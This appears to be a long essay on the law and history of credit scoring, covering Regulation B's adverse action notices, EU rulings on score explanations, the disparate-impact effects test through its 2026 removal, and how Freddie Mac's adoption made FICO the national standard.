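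The historian Louis Hyman argues in *Debtor Nation* (2011) that credit scores made discrimination look objective. Past inequality in jobs, housing and credit affects the seemingly neutral facts used to calculate a score, but the score itself has no visible connection to race or sex. Regulation B made this harder to detect because it requires lenders to record race only for certain home loans. Hyman's argument could be true alongside any of the other explanations for why lenders adopted scores. Scoring also benefited some applicants. A scorecard with no entry for sex would probably have treated many of the women who complained to the 1972 commission better than the loan officers had.

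Poon thinks Fair Isaac lost the argument about objectivity in Congress but then gained customers from the rules Congress passed, because the regulators enforcing them valued the consistency and records that scorecards provided.

Fair Isaac also had influence behind the scenes. David Hsia, a Federal Reserve attorney who wrote two articles on how the Act applied to lenders' methods, visited the company in June 1977 to learn how scoring worked. He came to regard statistics as the best check on whether a lender's practices were justified, but he ended one of the articles by admitting that almost everything about scoring and the Act was still unsettled.

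Poon's account fits the order of events better than the others, and much of it comes from hearings and trade journals of the time. Her evidence on how much the law increased sales is weaker, because it relies on the recollections of people such as Robert Sanderson, who had worked for the seller. Marron's view has more support from later years, when regulators began to describe scores as objective. The law may have done little to persuade Congress that scores were neutral, but much more to persuade bankers.

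### Reasons for refusal

Regulation B also requires a lender to tell a refused applicant the reasons, or that they have a right to know them. The lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons in an adverse action notice must be factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

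A scorecard produces a total, so a lender that rejects an applicant has to work out which factors to give as the reasons. The commentary to Regulation B lets the lender choose the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who scored at or just above the pass mark. It also accepts other methods.

The invented scorecard from earlier gives 40 points for owning a home, 54 for having a bank account, 20 for two to ten years in a job and 40 for more than ten, with a pass mark of 67. A renter with a bank account who has been in her job for one year scores 54, so the lender refuses her. The averages below are also invented.

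| | Her points | Average for all applicants | Shortfall | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 0 | 28 | 28 | 10 | 10 |
| Bank account | 54 | 46 | none | 41 | none |
| Years in job | 0 | 22 | 22 | 25 | 25 |

The applicant lost the most points on housing when compared with all applicants, but on time in her job when compared with people who just passed, because few of those people own homes either. A lender that reported only the largest shortfall would give her a different reason depending on the method, and Regulation B's commentary allows both.

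The notice does not have to tell a rejected applicant how or why a factor counted against her. It may say "length of employment" without saying that hers was too short. A lender must disclose a factor such as the age of her car even if she cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. She will not learn that she missed the loan by 13 points, or that staying in her job for another year would have added 20. Since 2011, under a rule in the Federal Register (2011), lenders have also had to disclose any credit score they used and the main factors that lowered it, but they can keep the points for each factor secret.

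Companies have reason to keep their scorecards secret, because a competitor could copy a published one. They can also argue that applicants who knew the points would adjust their answers. But secrecy limits who can check whether a system is "demonstrably" sound, since a lender may have to demonstrate this to an examiner or a court but not to an applicant it refused.

### Models without a table of points

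On a scorecard each answer adds a fixed number of points, so the lender can say how much each one contributed. In a machine learning model, the effect of one fact may depend on several others. For example, a model might refuse people who have both changed jobs and moved house in the past year, but approve people who have done only one. Neither fact alone explains the refusal, so any method that ranks them must use some convention to divide the effect between them.

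In May 2022 the CFPB (2022) announced that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms, and that not understanding their own model was no excuse. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) then addressed lenders who ticked the nearest item on the government's sample form. Under the circular, if a model refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. If a card company cut a customer's limit because of where he shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the company might have to name the kind of shop or the goods he bought. The circular noted that using a factor like this might also be illegal for other reasons.

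The agency withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, as CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records. They were among 67 documents that it said "should not be enforced or otherwise relied upon by the Bureau" during a review, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*. The withdrawal did not change the regulation, because the circulars had only interpreted it. The commentary still requires lenders to disclose the factors that their systems actually scored, even if those factors look strange. But lenders and applicants no longer have the agency's answers to the hard cases, and a lender that gives vague reasons has less cause to expect enforcement by the CFPB.

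### Two European rulings

European law addresses the same problem through data protection. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to certain significant decisions based solely on automated processing. People subject to such decisions can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), a woman who had been refused a bank loan asked SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, how it had computed her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms but kept the factors and weights secret, arguing that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the result,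 because the bank would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score and SCHUFA would not have made the decision. Producing the score can therefore count as an automated decision even when a person signs the refusal, if that person does little more than follow the score.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract that cost about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her finances inadequate. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The Court suggested that Dun & Bradstreet might instead tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. The renter in the invented example could be told that a second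 year in her job would bring her to 74 points, enough for the loan.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the secret against the customer's right to an explanation. This ruled out an Austrian law that generally denied people access whenever it would endanger a business secret, because the law fixed the outcome in advance.

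## Who has to prove discrimination: the effects test from 1976 to 2026

An adverse action notice tells a refused applicant which factors counted against her. It does not tell her whether those factors turn away more women than men, or more Black applicants than white ones. Until July 2026 she could raise that question under Regulation B by means of the effects test, which has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that one of the lender's practices disproportionately harms a protected group.
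2. The lender shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need.
3. The applicant shows that a different practice would meet the need as well and do less harm.

An applicant who fails at the first step loses, and the lender never has to defend its practice. If the applicant succeeds, the lender must succeed at the second step or lose. If both succeed, the case depends on the third step. The lender's motives do not matter at any step.

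### Griggs v. Duke Power

The effects test comes from employment law. Before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Duke Power Company hired Black workers at one of its North Carolina plants only into the labor department, where every job paid less than the lowest-paid job in any other department. Since 1955 the company had required a high school diploma of new employees in every department except labor. On the day the Act's employment provisions took effect in 1965, it also began requiring passing scores on two general aptitude tests. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

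The lower courts found that Duke Power had not intended to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court unanimously held that good intentions were not enough and that the company had to show its diploma and test requirements were related to the work. It could not, because it had never studied whether they predicted job performance, and white employees who had joined earlier without diplomas were doing their jobs well.

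*Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975) added the third step. In 1989 the Court changed the second step in *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio*. After that, an employer only had to produce some evidence of a business reason, and the employee had to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate. Congress reversed the change in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, so if the evidence about the business reason was evenly balanced, the employer would have won in 1990 but lost in 1992.

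### From jobs to loans

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to "discriminate against any applicant" on the grounds it lists and does not mention effects. The effects test entered credit law through House and Senate committee reports on the 1976 amendments. *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, acknowledges that the committees said courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives, and that they named *Griggs* as a guide. In January 1977 the Federal Reserve wrote this understanding into Regulation B. The official commentary relied on the employment cases for the burdens of proof.

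Lenders were in a very different position from Duke Power. An employer defending an aptitude test has to commission a study of whether it predicts performance, but a lender with a scorecard already has one, as BankersOnline reminded banks in 1996. *Credit Scoring and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (Hsia, 1978) describes judgmental lending as less precise and more subjective than scoring. Hsia, a Federal Reserve attorney, believed that statistics were the best check on a lender's practices. If he was right, a lender that relies on its loan officers still has to construct a defense. A lender whose system meets Regulation B's definition of statistically sound has much of the evidence it needs.

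### Two models and three steps

In an invented example, a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. It earns $100 on each good loan and loses $1,000 on each bad one. It could replace its current model with one that also counts rent payments.

| | Current model | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved from group A | 700 (70%) | 620 (62%) |
| Approved from group B | 400 (40%) | 480 (48%) |
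| Total loans | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Defaults | 55 | 58 |
| Profit | $49,500 | $46,200 |

For the first step, a refused applicant from group B needs both groups' approval rates under the current model. Group B's rate is 57% of group A's, well below the four-fifths threshold that federal agencies have long used as a rule of thumb in employment cases. But the applicant knows only that the lender refused her, and the lender may not know the rates either, because Regulation B generally bars lenders from recording applicants' race except for home loans.

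When an applicant's race is not recorded, experts estimate it from their surname and address, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and the rest to group A, and members of group B are three times as likely as members of group A to live in her neighborhood. The odds that she belongs to group B are (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × 3, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67%.

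Errors in these estimates can shrink the measured gap. If the expert puts 200 people from each group into the other one, the approval rates come out at 64% and 46%, and the gap falls from 30 points to 18. Errors can also exaggerate a gap, for example if the people the method mislabels from group A are mostly poor residents of group B's neighborhoods, whom the lender refuses more often. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, adopted in August 2026, calls such methods "dodgy" and objects that they make an agency infer the disparity before it can infer discrimination from it. That criticism is reasonable, but the estimates are necessary largely because the government told lenders not to collect the real figures.

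The second step is much easier. The lender uses the records it built the model from to show that people with lower scores default more often. The applicant could object that these records cover only people who received loans, but she cannot show how the others would have repaid.

The third step requires the applicant to produce the second column of the table. She would need the repayment records of thousands of borrowers and a statistician to build a rival model. If her lawsuit survives the lender's motion to dismiss, she can ask the court to order the lender to hand over its records. Those records will not include rent payments if the lender never asked about them.

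Even with the whole table, the two sides could disagree about whether the alternative works "as well", because it produces three more defaults and about 7% less profit. If the law demands equal performance, the lender keeps its current model, and if the law tolerates a small loss, the applicant wins. The three extra defaults could also be due to chance, so the data cannot reliably show which model is better, and whichever side has the burden of proof loses. The economists who looked for a less harmful insurance score in 2007 had a similar difficulty, even with five companies' records and a request from Congress.

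### Few judgments against scores

Court rulings against a credit scoring system under the effects test appear to be very rare. The best-known challenge is *Cherry v. Amoco Oil*, which a federal court in Georgia decided in 1980. Amoco had refused a gasoline credit card to a white woman who lived in a mostly Black part of Atlanta, and its scoring system gave low ratings to ZIP codes where its customers had often paid late. The court accepted that the effects test applied to credit, but she lost because she had not shown that the ratings disproportionately hurt Amoco's Black applicants.

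In a later case over credit scores in home insurance, Patrick Ojo, a Black homeowner in Texas, sued Farmers after his premium rose. In 2011 the Texas Supreme Court held that state law did not prohibit insurers from using race-neutral credit scores, even if doing so caused a racial disparity.

Most of the other ECOA decisions the Office of Legal Counsel discusses do not involve a formula. In *Miller v. American Express* (1982), for instance, the company canceled a widow's card because her husband had died. The car loan cases of the 2000s were mainly about dealers who could add a markup to the interest rate the lender had set based on credit risk. Plaintiffs accepted the lender's calculation and challenged the dealers' discretion over markups, for which lenders had no validation study.

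Cubita and Hartmann (2006) criticized the courts in the car loan cases for assuming that ECOA covers disparate impact without examining its text. The Office of Legal Counsel made the same complaint, finding that three federal appeals courts had assumed the point for the sake of argument and that only the Ninth Circuit, in *Miller*, had said after reasoned analysis that a plaintiff need not show intent. *Miller* was about the violation of a specific rule in Regulation B, so it did not settle the question. The effects test survived in credit law for almost fifty years without a clear ruling from an appeals court, partly because few people had the evidence to bring a case that would force one.

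### Housing and HUD's algorithm defenses

Mortgage applicants can also rely on the Fair Housing Act of 1968. In 2013, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) adopted a rule that recognized disparate impact under the Act and set out the three steps. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed by five votes to four that the Act covers disparate impact. The plaintiff, a Dallas group that helped low-income families find homes, argued that Texas gave too many tax credits for low-income housing in Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs.

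The Court relied on the Act's wording, which makes it unlawful to refuse to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race. That phrase describes a result, whatever the motive. The Court also noted that nine appeals courts had already accepted disparate impact claims when Congress amended the Act in 1988 and kept those words.

But the Court said a statistical gap is not enough. The plaintiff has to identify the policy that causes it, and defendants must have room to explain the interests their policies serve. When the case went back to the trial court, the Dallas group lost because the court found it had not identified a specific policy that caused the disparity.

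In August 2019 HUD proposed special defenses for landlords, lenders and insurers whose algorithmic models had a disparate impact. A defendant could escape liability in any of three ways:

- by listing the model's inputs and showing that none was a close substitute for a protected characteristic and that the model predicted risk;
- by showing that a recognized third party that sets industry standards had produced the model, and that the defendant used it as intended;
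- by having a neutral expert confirm that the model was sound.

HUD's third defense used the phrases "empirically derived" and "demonstrably and statistically sound", which Regulation B applies to scoring systems. Congress had made soundness a condition for awarding points for age. HUD would have made it a defense to a claim of racial disparity, even though such disparity has little to do with how well a model predicts. The second defense was broader, because a lender that bought its model from a leading vendor could have defeated the claim in the example without showing that the model predicted anything. The applicant would then have had no claim under HUD's rule to make the lender switch to the alternative.

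HUD dropped these defenses from its final rule in September 2020, saying it was too early to regulate algorithms so directly. It kept other changes that favored defendants, but a federal court in Massachusetts suspended the rule the following month, before it took effect. HUD restored the 2013 approach in 2023, and that September a federal court in Washington, D.C., upheld the rule against a challenge from insurers, who appealed.

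HUD then changed its mind again. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule* (2026), the department sent a new draft to the White House budget office in August 2025 and told the appeals court in December that it was reconsidering the rule. On January 14, 2026, it proposed to delete the rule and leave the standards to the courts. Spencer Fane's *HUD Moves to Dismantle Its Disparate Impact Framework* (2026) reports that HUD said the repeal would not change the Act or prevent claims that courts recognize. HUD does not appear to have issued a final repeal by early December 2026. Even if HUD repeals the rule, *Inclusive Communities* will still bind the lower courts.

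### The 2026 amendment

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) went further with Regulation B. On April 22, 2026, following an April 2025 executive order that told agencies to stop using disparate impact liability as far as possible, it published a rule under which ECOA "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The comment period lasted 32 days and included Thanksgiving. Consumer Finance Monitor, a blog by lawyers for the industry, reported that many comments came in late and were brief statements of opposition.

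The CFPB reasoned that ECOA lacks the wording about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other laws, and that the Federal Reserve had taken the test from committee reports. It acknowledged that people had relied on the old rule but gave more weight to the statute's wording. Lenders still may not use a neutral factor as a proxy if they choose or apply it intending to favor or harm a protected group.

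Different rules would require different evidence from the two sides in the invented example.

| Rule | Evidence from the applicant | Evidence from the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B, 1977 to July 2026 | The gap between 70% and 40%, then the alternative model | The current model predicts default |
| HUD's 2023 rule, home loans only | The same | The current model serves a substantial, legitimate interest |
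| HUD's 2019 proposal, never in force | The gap and its cause, and a flaw in whichever defense the lender chooses | A list of harmless inputs, a recognized vendor or an expert's approval |
| Regulation B since July 21, 2026 | The lender chose the model in order to disadvantage group B | No justification for the gap alone |

The last row is much harder for an applicant to satisfy than the others. Suppose she somehow obtained the full table and sent it to the lender, which kept its current model because it was more profitable. Under *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case that courts often follow on questions of intent, knowing that a policy will harm a group is different from adopting it because of that harm, so the lender would very likely win.

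The FTC argues that the effects test is unnecessary for catching disguised discrimination because judges have long experience in detecting false excuses. That experience is more useful with loan officers, who may leave emails or treat two similar people differently, than with scorecards, whose developers may have included a variable because it predicts default, without ever thinking about race.

The change has already affected the FTC's cases. In 2025 the agency dropped its charge that the car dealer group Asbury Automotive had discriminated against Black and Latino customers, because it lacked evidence of disparate treatment and could proceed only on disparate impact. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it would bring no more disparate impact claims. It also modified three earlier settlements, as Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims* reports.

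### The argument over the text

Both sides start from *Inclusive Communities*, under which a discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the actors' mindset, and if that reading fits the law's purpose. The Office of Legal Counsel points out that the employment laws forbid practices that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee, while ECOA contains no similar phrase. Winnie Taylor, a law professor who supports disparate impact claims under ECOA, conceded in 2018 that the Court's textual analysis does not help those claims.

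In their lawsuit, consumer groups reply that ECOA prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and that the Court used the same words in *Griggs* to describe barriers that discriminate without any intent (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The *Griggs* wording shows that lawyers in the 1970s could speak of discriminating "on the basis of" race without implying a motive. But that wording was the Court's own, and the Court later traced the ruling to the phrase "otherwise adversely affect" in Title VII. On the text alone, the government has the better argument.

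The history is more favorable to the consumer groups. The government dismisses the committee reports because Congress wrote the ban in 1974 and the reports date from 1975 and 1976, and it argues that a later Congress cannot explain what an earlier one meant. This is a good answer for sex and marital status, which were in the original Act, but a weaker one for race, which Congress added in 1976 in the same bill that the Senate report recommended reading in light of *Griggs*. The government still replies that Congress kept the old verb, "discriminate against", and that reports are not law.

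The two sides also disagree about what Congress deleted, though the deletion is poor evidence for either side. An early Senate bill would have defined discrimination as any "arbitrary action" based on a characteristic attributable to sex or marital status. The Office of Legal Counsel treats this as a broad definition that Congress rejected. The consumer groups, apparently referring to the same deletion, say Congress removed language that would have limited the law to intentional discrimination.

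The two sides also dispute whether Congress approved the effects test by leaving it alone. The NCLC emphasizes that Congress amended the Act repeatedly over fifty years without objecting, and eight federal agencies jointly endorsed disparate impact claims in 1994. The government replies that Congress can ratify only a settled interpretation, and that no appeals court had squarely decided the issue by 2010, when Congress last had an opportunity to ratify one. On this argument, the scarcity of lawsuits counts against the test.

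The agencies' opinions matter less than they once did. In 2018 the Office of Legal Counsel informally told the CFPB that it could reasonably read ECOA to cover disparate impact. Courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Courts therefore owe no deference to the Federal Reserve's 1977 reading or the CFPB's 2026 reading.

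### The constitutional objection

The Trump administration also objects to disparate impact liability in principle. The FTC argues that companies that fear lawsuits over statistical gaps will adjust their decisions until the racial numbers balance, and that a government that pushes them to do so violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Justice Antonin Scalia raised this possibility in 2009. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment were unconstitutional for this reason. The Office of Legal Counsel adds that businesses spend millions of dollars a year testing neutral practices for unequal effects and pass much of the cost on to customers.

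In the example, changing models would move 80 loans from group A to group B. A critic can say the lender would be switching because of race, since it would not otherwise give up $3,300. A defender can answer that neither model uses anyone's race and that the 80 new borrowers in group B would qualify under the same rule as everyone else. The critic's objection is stronger against a lender that adjusts a model until it reaches a target than against one that compares two models it might have chosen anyway.

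The Justice Department has suggested limits that might avoid the constitutional problem in employment law. One is that the alternative must serve the employer's goals "just as well". If courts applied the same limit to credit, the three extra defaults could defeat the claim.

### The lawsuits and the states

Two nonprofit groups, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, filed the first suit against the new Regulation B on May 27, 2026, in the federal court in Washington, D.C. The companies help lenders and others find and reduce bias in their models. They have a commercial stake, since lenders have less reason to pay for such work if the law no longer covers disparate impact. Besides arguing about the statute, the plaintiffs say that the CFPB ignored important comments, analyzed the costs inadequately and had no lawful director. If they win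 only on those procedural points, the agency could issue the rule again, and what ECOA means would remain unsettled.

The plaintiffs did not ask the court to block the rule during the case, so it took effect on July 21. The last brief is due on January 12, 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. Its lawyers expect the plaintiffs to win in the lower courts but face a skeptical Supreme Court, and they suspect that the administration wanted a case that could get there.

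The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on October 29. Rouzer notes that the NCLC is among the organizations representing them, so it is an advocate in the case as well as a critic of the rule. Neither court appears to have ruled by early December 2026.

Disparate impact claims about mortgages can continue under the Fair Housing Act, but applicants for credit cards, car loans and personal loans must rely mainly on state law. Every state except Mississippi has a law on credit discrimination, though not all of these laws cover disparate impact. The NCLC considers the laws of California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York strong. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may break state law, and in May 2026 Maryland amended its fair housing law to cover discriminatory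 effects. Lenders are challenging New Jersey's disparate impact rule in court.

In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). A lender that uses one model across the country may therefore have to justify its results in New York but not in a state without such a rule.

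## How one score became the national standard

The gasoline-card formula in *Cherry v. Amoco Oil* was Amoco's own. An applicant who failed it could try another company, whose scorecard might give points for different facts. By about 2000 most large American lenders were buying the same brand of score from three credit bureaus, so a person with a low score at one lender had a low score nearly everywhere.

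### From the scorecard to the score

For years Fair Isaac made little use of credit bureau data. Its analysts took only five facts from the credit reports in lenders' files, and it promoted some scorecards as a way to avoid paying for reports at all. According to Poon, this changed in the late 1970s, when a contact at the First National Bank of Kansas suggested a scorecard that used only bureau data. The women who coded files at home began copying every loan and credit card on a report, line by line. Analysts then had hundreds of new variables to test, such as how close a customer was to the limit on her most heavily used card.

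Fair Isaac called the product PreScore and sold it to banks that mailed credit card offers. Until then, a bank would set absolute requirements and drop anyone who failed one. With PreScore, a bank could rank people who had never applied to it and decide how far down the ranking to send offers.

At first Fair Isaac built a separate PreScore for each bank, because it believed that a good scorecard had to come from a lender's own customers. But banks that operated nationwide bought data from several bureaus and did not want to pay for several scorecards. Fair Isaac tried to design a single scorecard that would work at every bureau, but the bureaus recorded different facts in different ways, so it gave in to its clients and made one general-purpose version for each bureau, which ran on the bureau's computers. Lenders that were too new or too small to have useful records could now use scoring.

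Scoring companies then began to sell scores instead of scorecards. Fair Isaac's competitor Management Decision Systems brought out a bureau score in 1987, mainly to predict bankruptcy. Fair Isaac followed in 1989 with what lenders came to call the FICO score. Fishelson-Holstine explains that each bureau had ten FICO scorecards for different kinds of borrowers, and that Fair Isaac aligned them so that the same score meant the same odds of repayment on all ten.

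A FICO score reflects how a person has paid past debts, how much they owe, how long they have used credit, what kinds of credit they have and whether they have recently looked for more. It does not include income or occupation. Poon (2009), in *From New Deal institutions to capital markets*, explains that collecting such facts and keeping them reliable would cost the bureaus too much, even when lenders may legally consider them. Weinberg found that commercial pressure also removed the older systems' questions about addresses and telephones.

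The change also helped the reputation of scoring, because everything in a bureau score has an obvious connection with borrowing.

### A number that follows the person

Unlike a score from a lender's own scorecard, which had no use after the lending decision, a credit bureau score exists before a person applies for credit, and any lender can buy it. People began to speak of "my credit score" as a personal trait, like their height.

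Freddie Mac encouraged this way of thinking when it treated the FICO score as a measure of "creditworthiness" in a 1996 report for a Senate committee. Most people understood creditworthiness as part of a person's character. Poon objects that a FICO score changes with each month's bills and that it describes how people with similar records have behaved as a group. Fishelson-Holstine also wrote that the odds of repayment at a given score differ between lenders and change over time, and that only the ranking of borrowers is supposed to hold. This became important once investors started to set prices by the score.

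### The Boston study

Mortgage lenders were late to adopt scoring. In the early 1990s their underwriters, the employees who decide on loan applications, still worked from thick rulebooks. Federal data showed that they refused Black and Hispanic applicants far more often than white ones. But as HUD pointed out, the data left out applicants' credit histories, debts and wealth, so nobody could tell how much of the gap came from discrimination.

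Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston asked local lenders for the missing facts and released their results in 1992. In the version that Munnell, Tootell, Browne and McEneaney published in 1996, lenders had refused 28% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10% of white applicants. Lenders would have refused about 20% of white applicants with the same finances, properties and neighborhoods as the minority applicants, 8 percentage points below the rate for minority applicants. Applicants with spotless records nearly always got loans, whatever their race. But most applicants had some flaw, and the researchers thought underwriters were more willing to overlook flaws in white applicants.

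Economists argued about the study for years. Some found errors in the data. Others said that if lenders held Black applicants to a higher standard, approved Black borrowers should default less often than white borrowers, and that they did not. This argument relies on average default rates, which can differ for many reasons, while discrimination would affect borderline applicants. Stephen Ross and John Yinger reanalyzed the data in *The Color of Credit* (2002) and concluded that the main result held up.

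The study was good evidence that human discretion worked against minority applicants. Although it did not test any formula, it led to calls for more objective underwriting, according to *Automated Underwriting* (2003), by Gates, Waldron and Zorn, three Freddie Mac employees. The paper also reports that lenders wanted a faster process because so many people refinanced when interest rates fell in 1992 and 1993 that a loan took two months on average to close.

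### Freddie Mac chooses FICO

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac package the mortgages they buy into securities, and lenders that want to sell to them tend to follow their rules. By the early 1990s, the two companies could not fully trust the credit reports they received, because mortgage brokers merged reports from several bureaus into one and could edit the result. Brokers earned a commission on each loan, and some changed the reports in borrowers' favor. Freddie Mac wanted credit data that brokers could not alter.

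In February 1995 Freddie Mac released Loan Prospector, software that used a statistical model of default to evaluate the borrower, the property and the loan together. Freddie Mac had enough mortgage records to work out which bureau data best predicted mortgage default, but it chose to put the ready-made FICO score into the model instead. Poon could not establish why. Fair Isaac had been hoping to design a special score for mortgages.

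In a letter of July 11, 1995, Freddie Mac told lenders to look for a credit score of 660 or more. In its data, borrowers below 620 were 18 times as likely to go into foreclosure as those above 660. Fannie Mae adopted the same threshold in October. Industry insiders told Poon that Fannie Mae had little choice, because lenders were selling it the loans that Freddie Mac's software had rejected. Marketplace calls 1995 the turning point for the FICO score. By 2002, about two-thirds of home mortgages went through automated underwriting, according to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006).

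Both companies meant 660 as a guide, since a large down payment could make up for a lower score, but lenders and investors soon treated it as the border between "prime" and "subprime" borrowers.

### Claims about fair lending

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Credit Scoring Overview* (2003) included comments from both sides of the debate over scoring and fair lending. Ellen Roche of Freddie Mac called scoring "the fastest and fairest way to evaluate credit" and said the company's Loan Prospector system promoted fair decisions because it was "blind to an applicant's race and ethnicity". Peter McCorkell, Fair Isaac's general counsel, wrote that scoring was "both fair and effective" for minority borrowers. He conceded that it led to more refusals for some minorities but thought people who objected to this were asking the wrong question. He defined a fair system as one that "assesses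 credit risk consistently regardless of race, national origin, or income".

In the terms used earlier, Roche claimed blindness and McCorkell claimed accuracy. Neither claimed equal results, though a reader who saw only the word "fair" could easily have thought they did.

They also had evidence from a bank whose loan officers freely overrode its scores. In 1999 the Justice Department settled a case against the bank, Deposit Guaranty, over the officers' decisions, not the scoring model.

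Calvin Bradford, a fair lending consultant, answered both companies with an example. Of 100,000 applicants, 30,000 score below 620, and 3,000 of those will default. A lender that refuses everyone below 620 avoids those defaults but also turns away 27,000 people who would have repaid. If all 10,000 minority applicants score below 620, it refuses them all, including the 9,000 who would have repaid. Bradford suggested that the law might forbid a cut-off with such effects unless more than half of the people below it would default. Few lenders could survive lending to groups with default rates that high. For example, the invented lender that earned $100 on a good loan and lost $1,000 on a bad one would lose money even if nine out of ten borrowers repaid.

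Bradford's other objections were harder to answer. McCorkell had repeated Fair Isaac's claim of a 20 to 30% improvement on human judgment, but Bradford noted that the comparison covered lenders who were already looking to replace their old systems. Credit bureau files also leave out many of the events that cause mortgage defaults, such as divorce or losing a job. McCorkell agreed that lenders relied too heavily on scores not designed for mortgages.

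### Freddie Mac's comparison with human underwriters

The best-known evidence for automated underwriting came from a 2001 study by Gates, Perry and Zorn, who worked for Freddie Mac. The study used nearly 1,000 mortgages from 1993 and 1994 that Freddie Mac had bought from a large lender under an affordable housing program. Human underwriters had rated each loan "accept" or "caution". The researchers rated the same loans with Loan Prospector and checked which borrowers had fallen 90 days behind by mid-2001. The table gives delinquency relative to the average for all the loans, which is set to 1.

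| Underwriters | Loan Prospector | Share of loans, 1995 version | Delinquency, 1995 version | Share of loans, 2000 version | Delinquency, 2000 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 24.0% | 0.21 | 44.7% | 0.66 |
| Caution | Accept | 20.8% | 0.21 | 42.7% | 0.75 |
| Accept | Caution | 27.5% | 1.75 | 6.9% | 3.52 |
| Caution | Caution | 27.7% | 1.52 | 5.8% | 2.55 |

When the underwriters and the 1995 software disagreed, the software was right far more often. Loans that only the software accepted went bad at a fifth of the average rate, and loans that only the underwriters accepted went bad at 1.75 times the average. The figures also imply that the underwriters did no better than chance on this sample. Overall, the loans they accepted went bad at about 1.03 times the average rate, and the loans they marked "caution" went bad at about 0.96 times the average.

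The sample, however, put human judgment at a disadvantage. A lender's staff had already approved every loan in it, so much of the risk that people could detect was gone before the test began. Durand had noticed this selection bias in 1941. The study also cannot show how the software would have treated applicants the lender refused.

The number of approvals depended on how much risk Freddie Mac chose to accept. The 1995 software accepted 45% of the loans, fewer than the underwriters' 52%. The 2000 version accepted 87%, and those loans went bad more than three times as often as the ones the 1995 version accepted, though still less often than the ones the underwriters accepted. Much of the gain in access therefore came from a looser standard. Among applicants with low and moderate incomes in 2002, the 1995 version would have accepted about 52%, while the version then in use accepted 83%.

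Freddie Mac had a large stake in the result. Inside Mortgage Finance reported that the study could affect new class actions against Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, and that HUD investigated whether their systems had hurt minority homebuyers.

Later research supports the main finding but leaves some cases unsettled. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomized experiment in car lending, the kind of test that was missing in 1979. Algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriting and had 6.8% fewer defaults. But Khoei (2025) finds that automated underwriting of car loans got much worse relative to human underwriting during the Covid-19 pandemic, when past data became a poor guide. Changes in house prices tested mortgage scoring in a similar way in 2006.

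### Pricing loans at a distance

Before 1995 an investor who bought a pool of mortgages knew little about the borrowers. Lenders graded loans with letters, but one lender's A-minus was much like another's B. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac dealt with this by buying only A loans and guaranteeing them. Once each loan came with a FICO score, the broker, the lender, the rating agency and the investor could all work from the same number.

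The rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) did much to spread the FICO score. S&P checked lenders' underwriting software, used FICO scores as a benchmark and endorsed rules like those of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In 1998, half of the prime loans and 30% of the other loans had a credit score in their underwriting data. By 2003, virtually all did.

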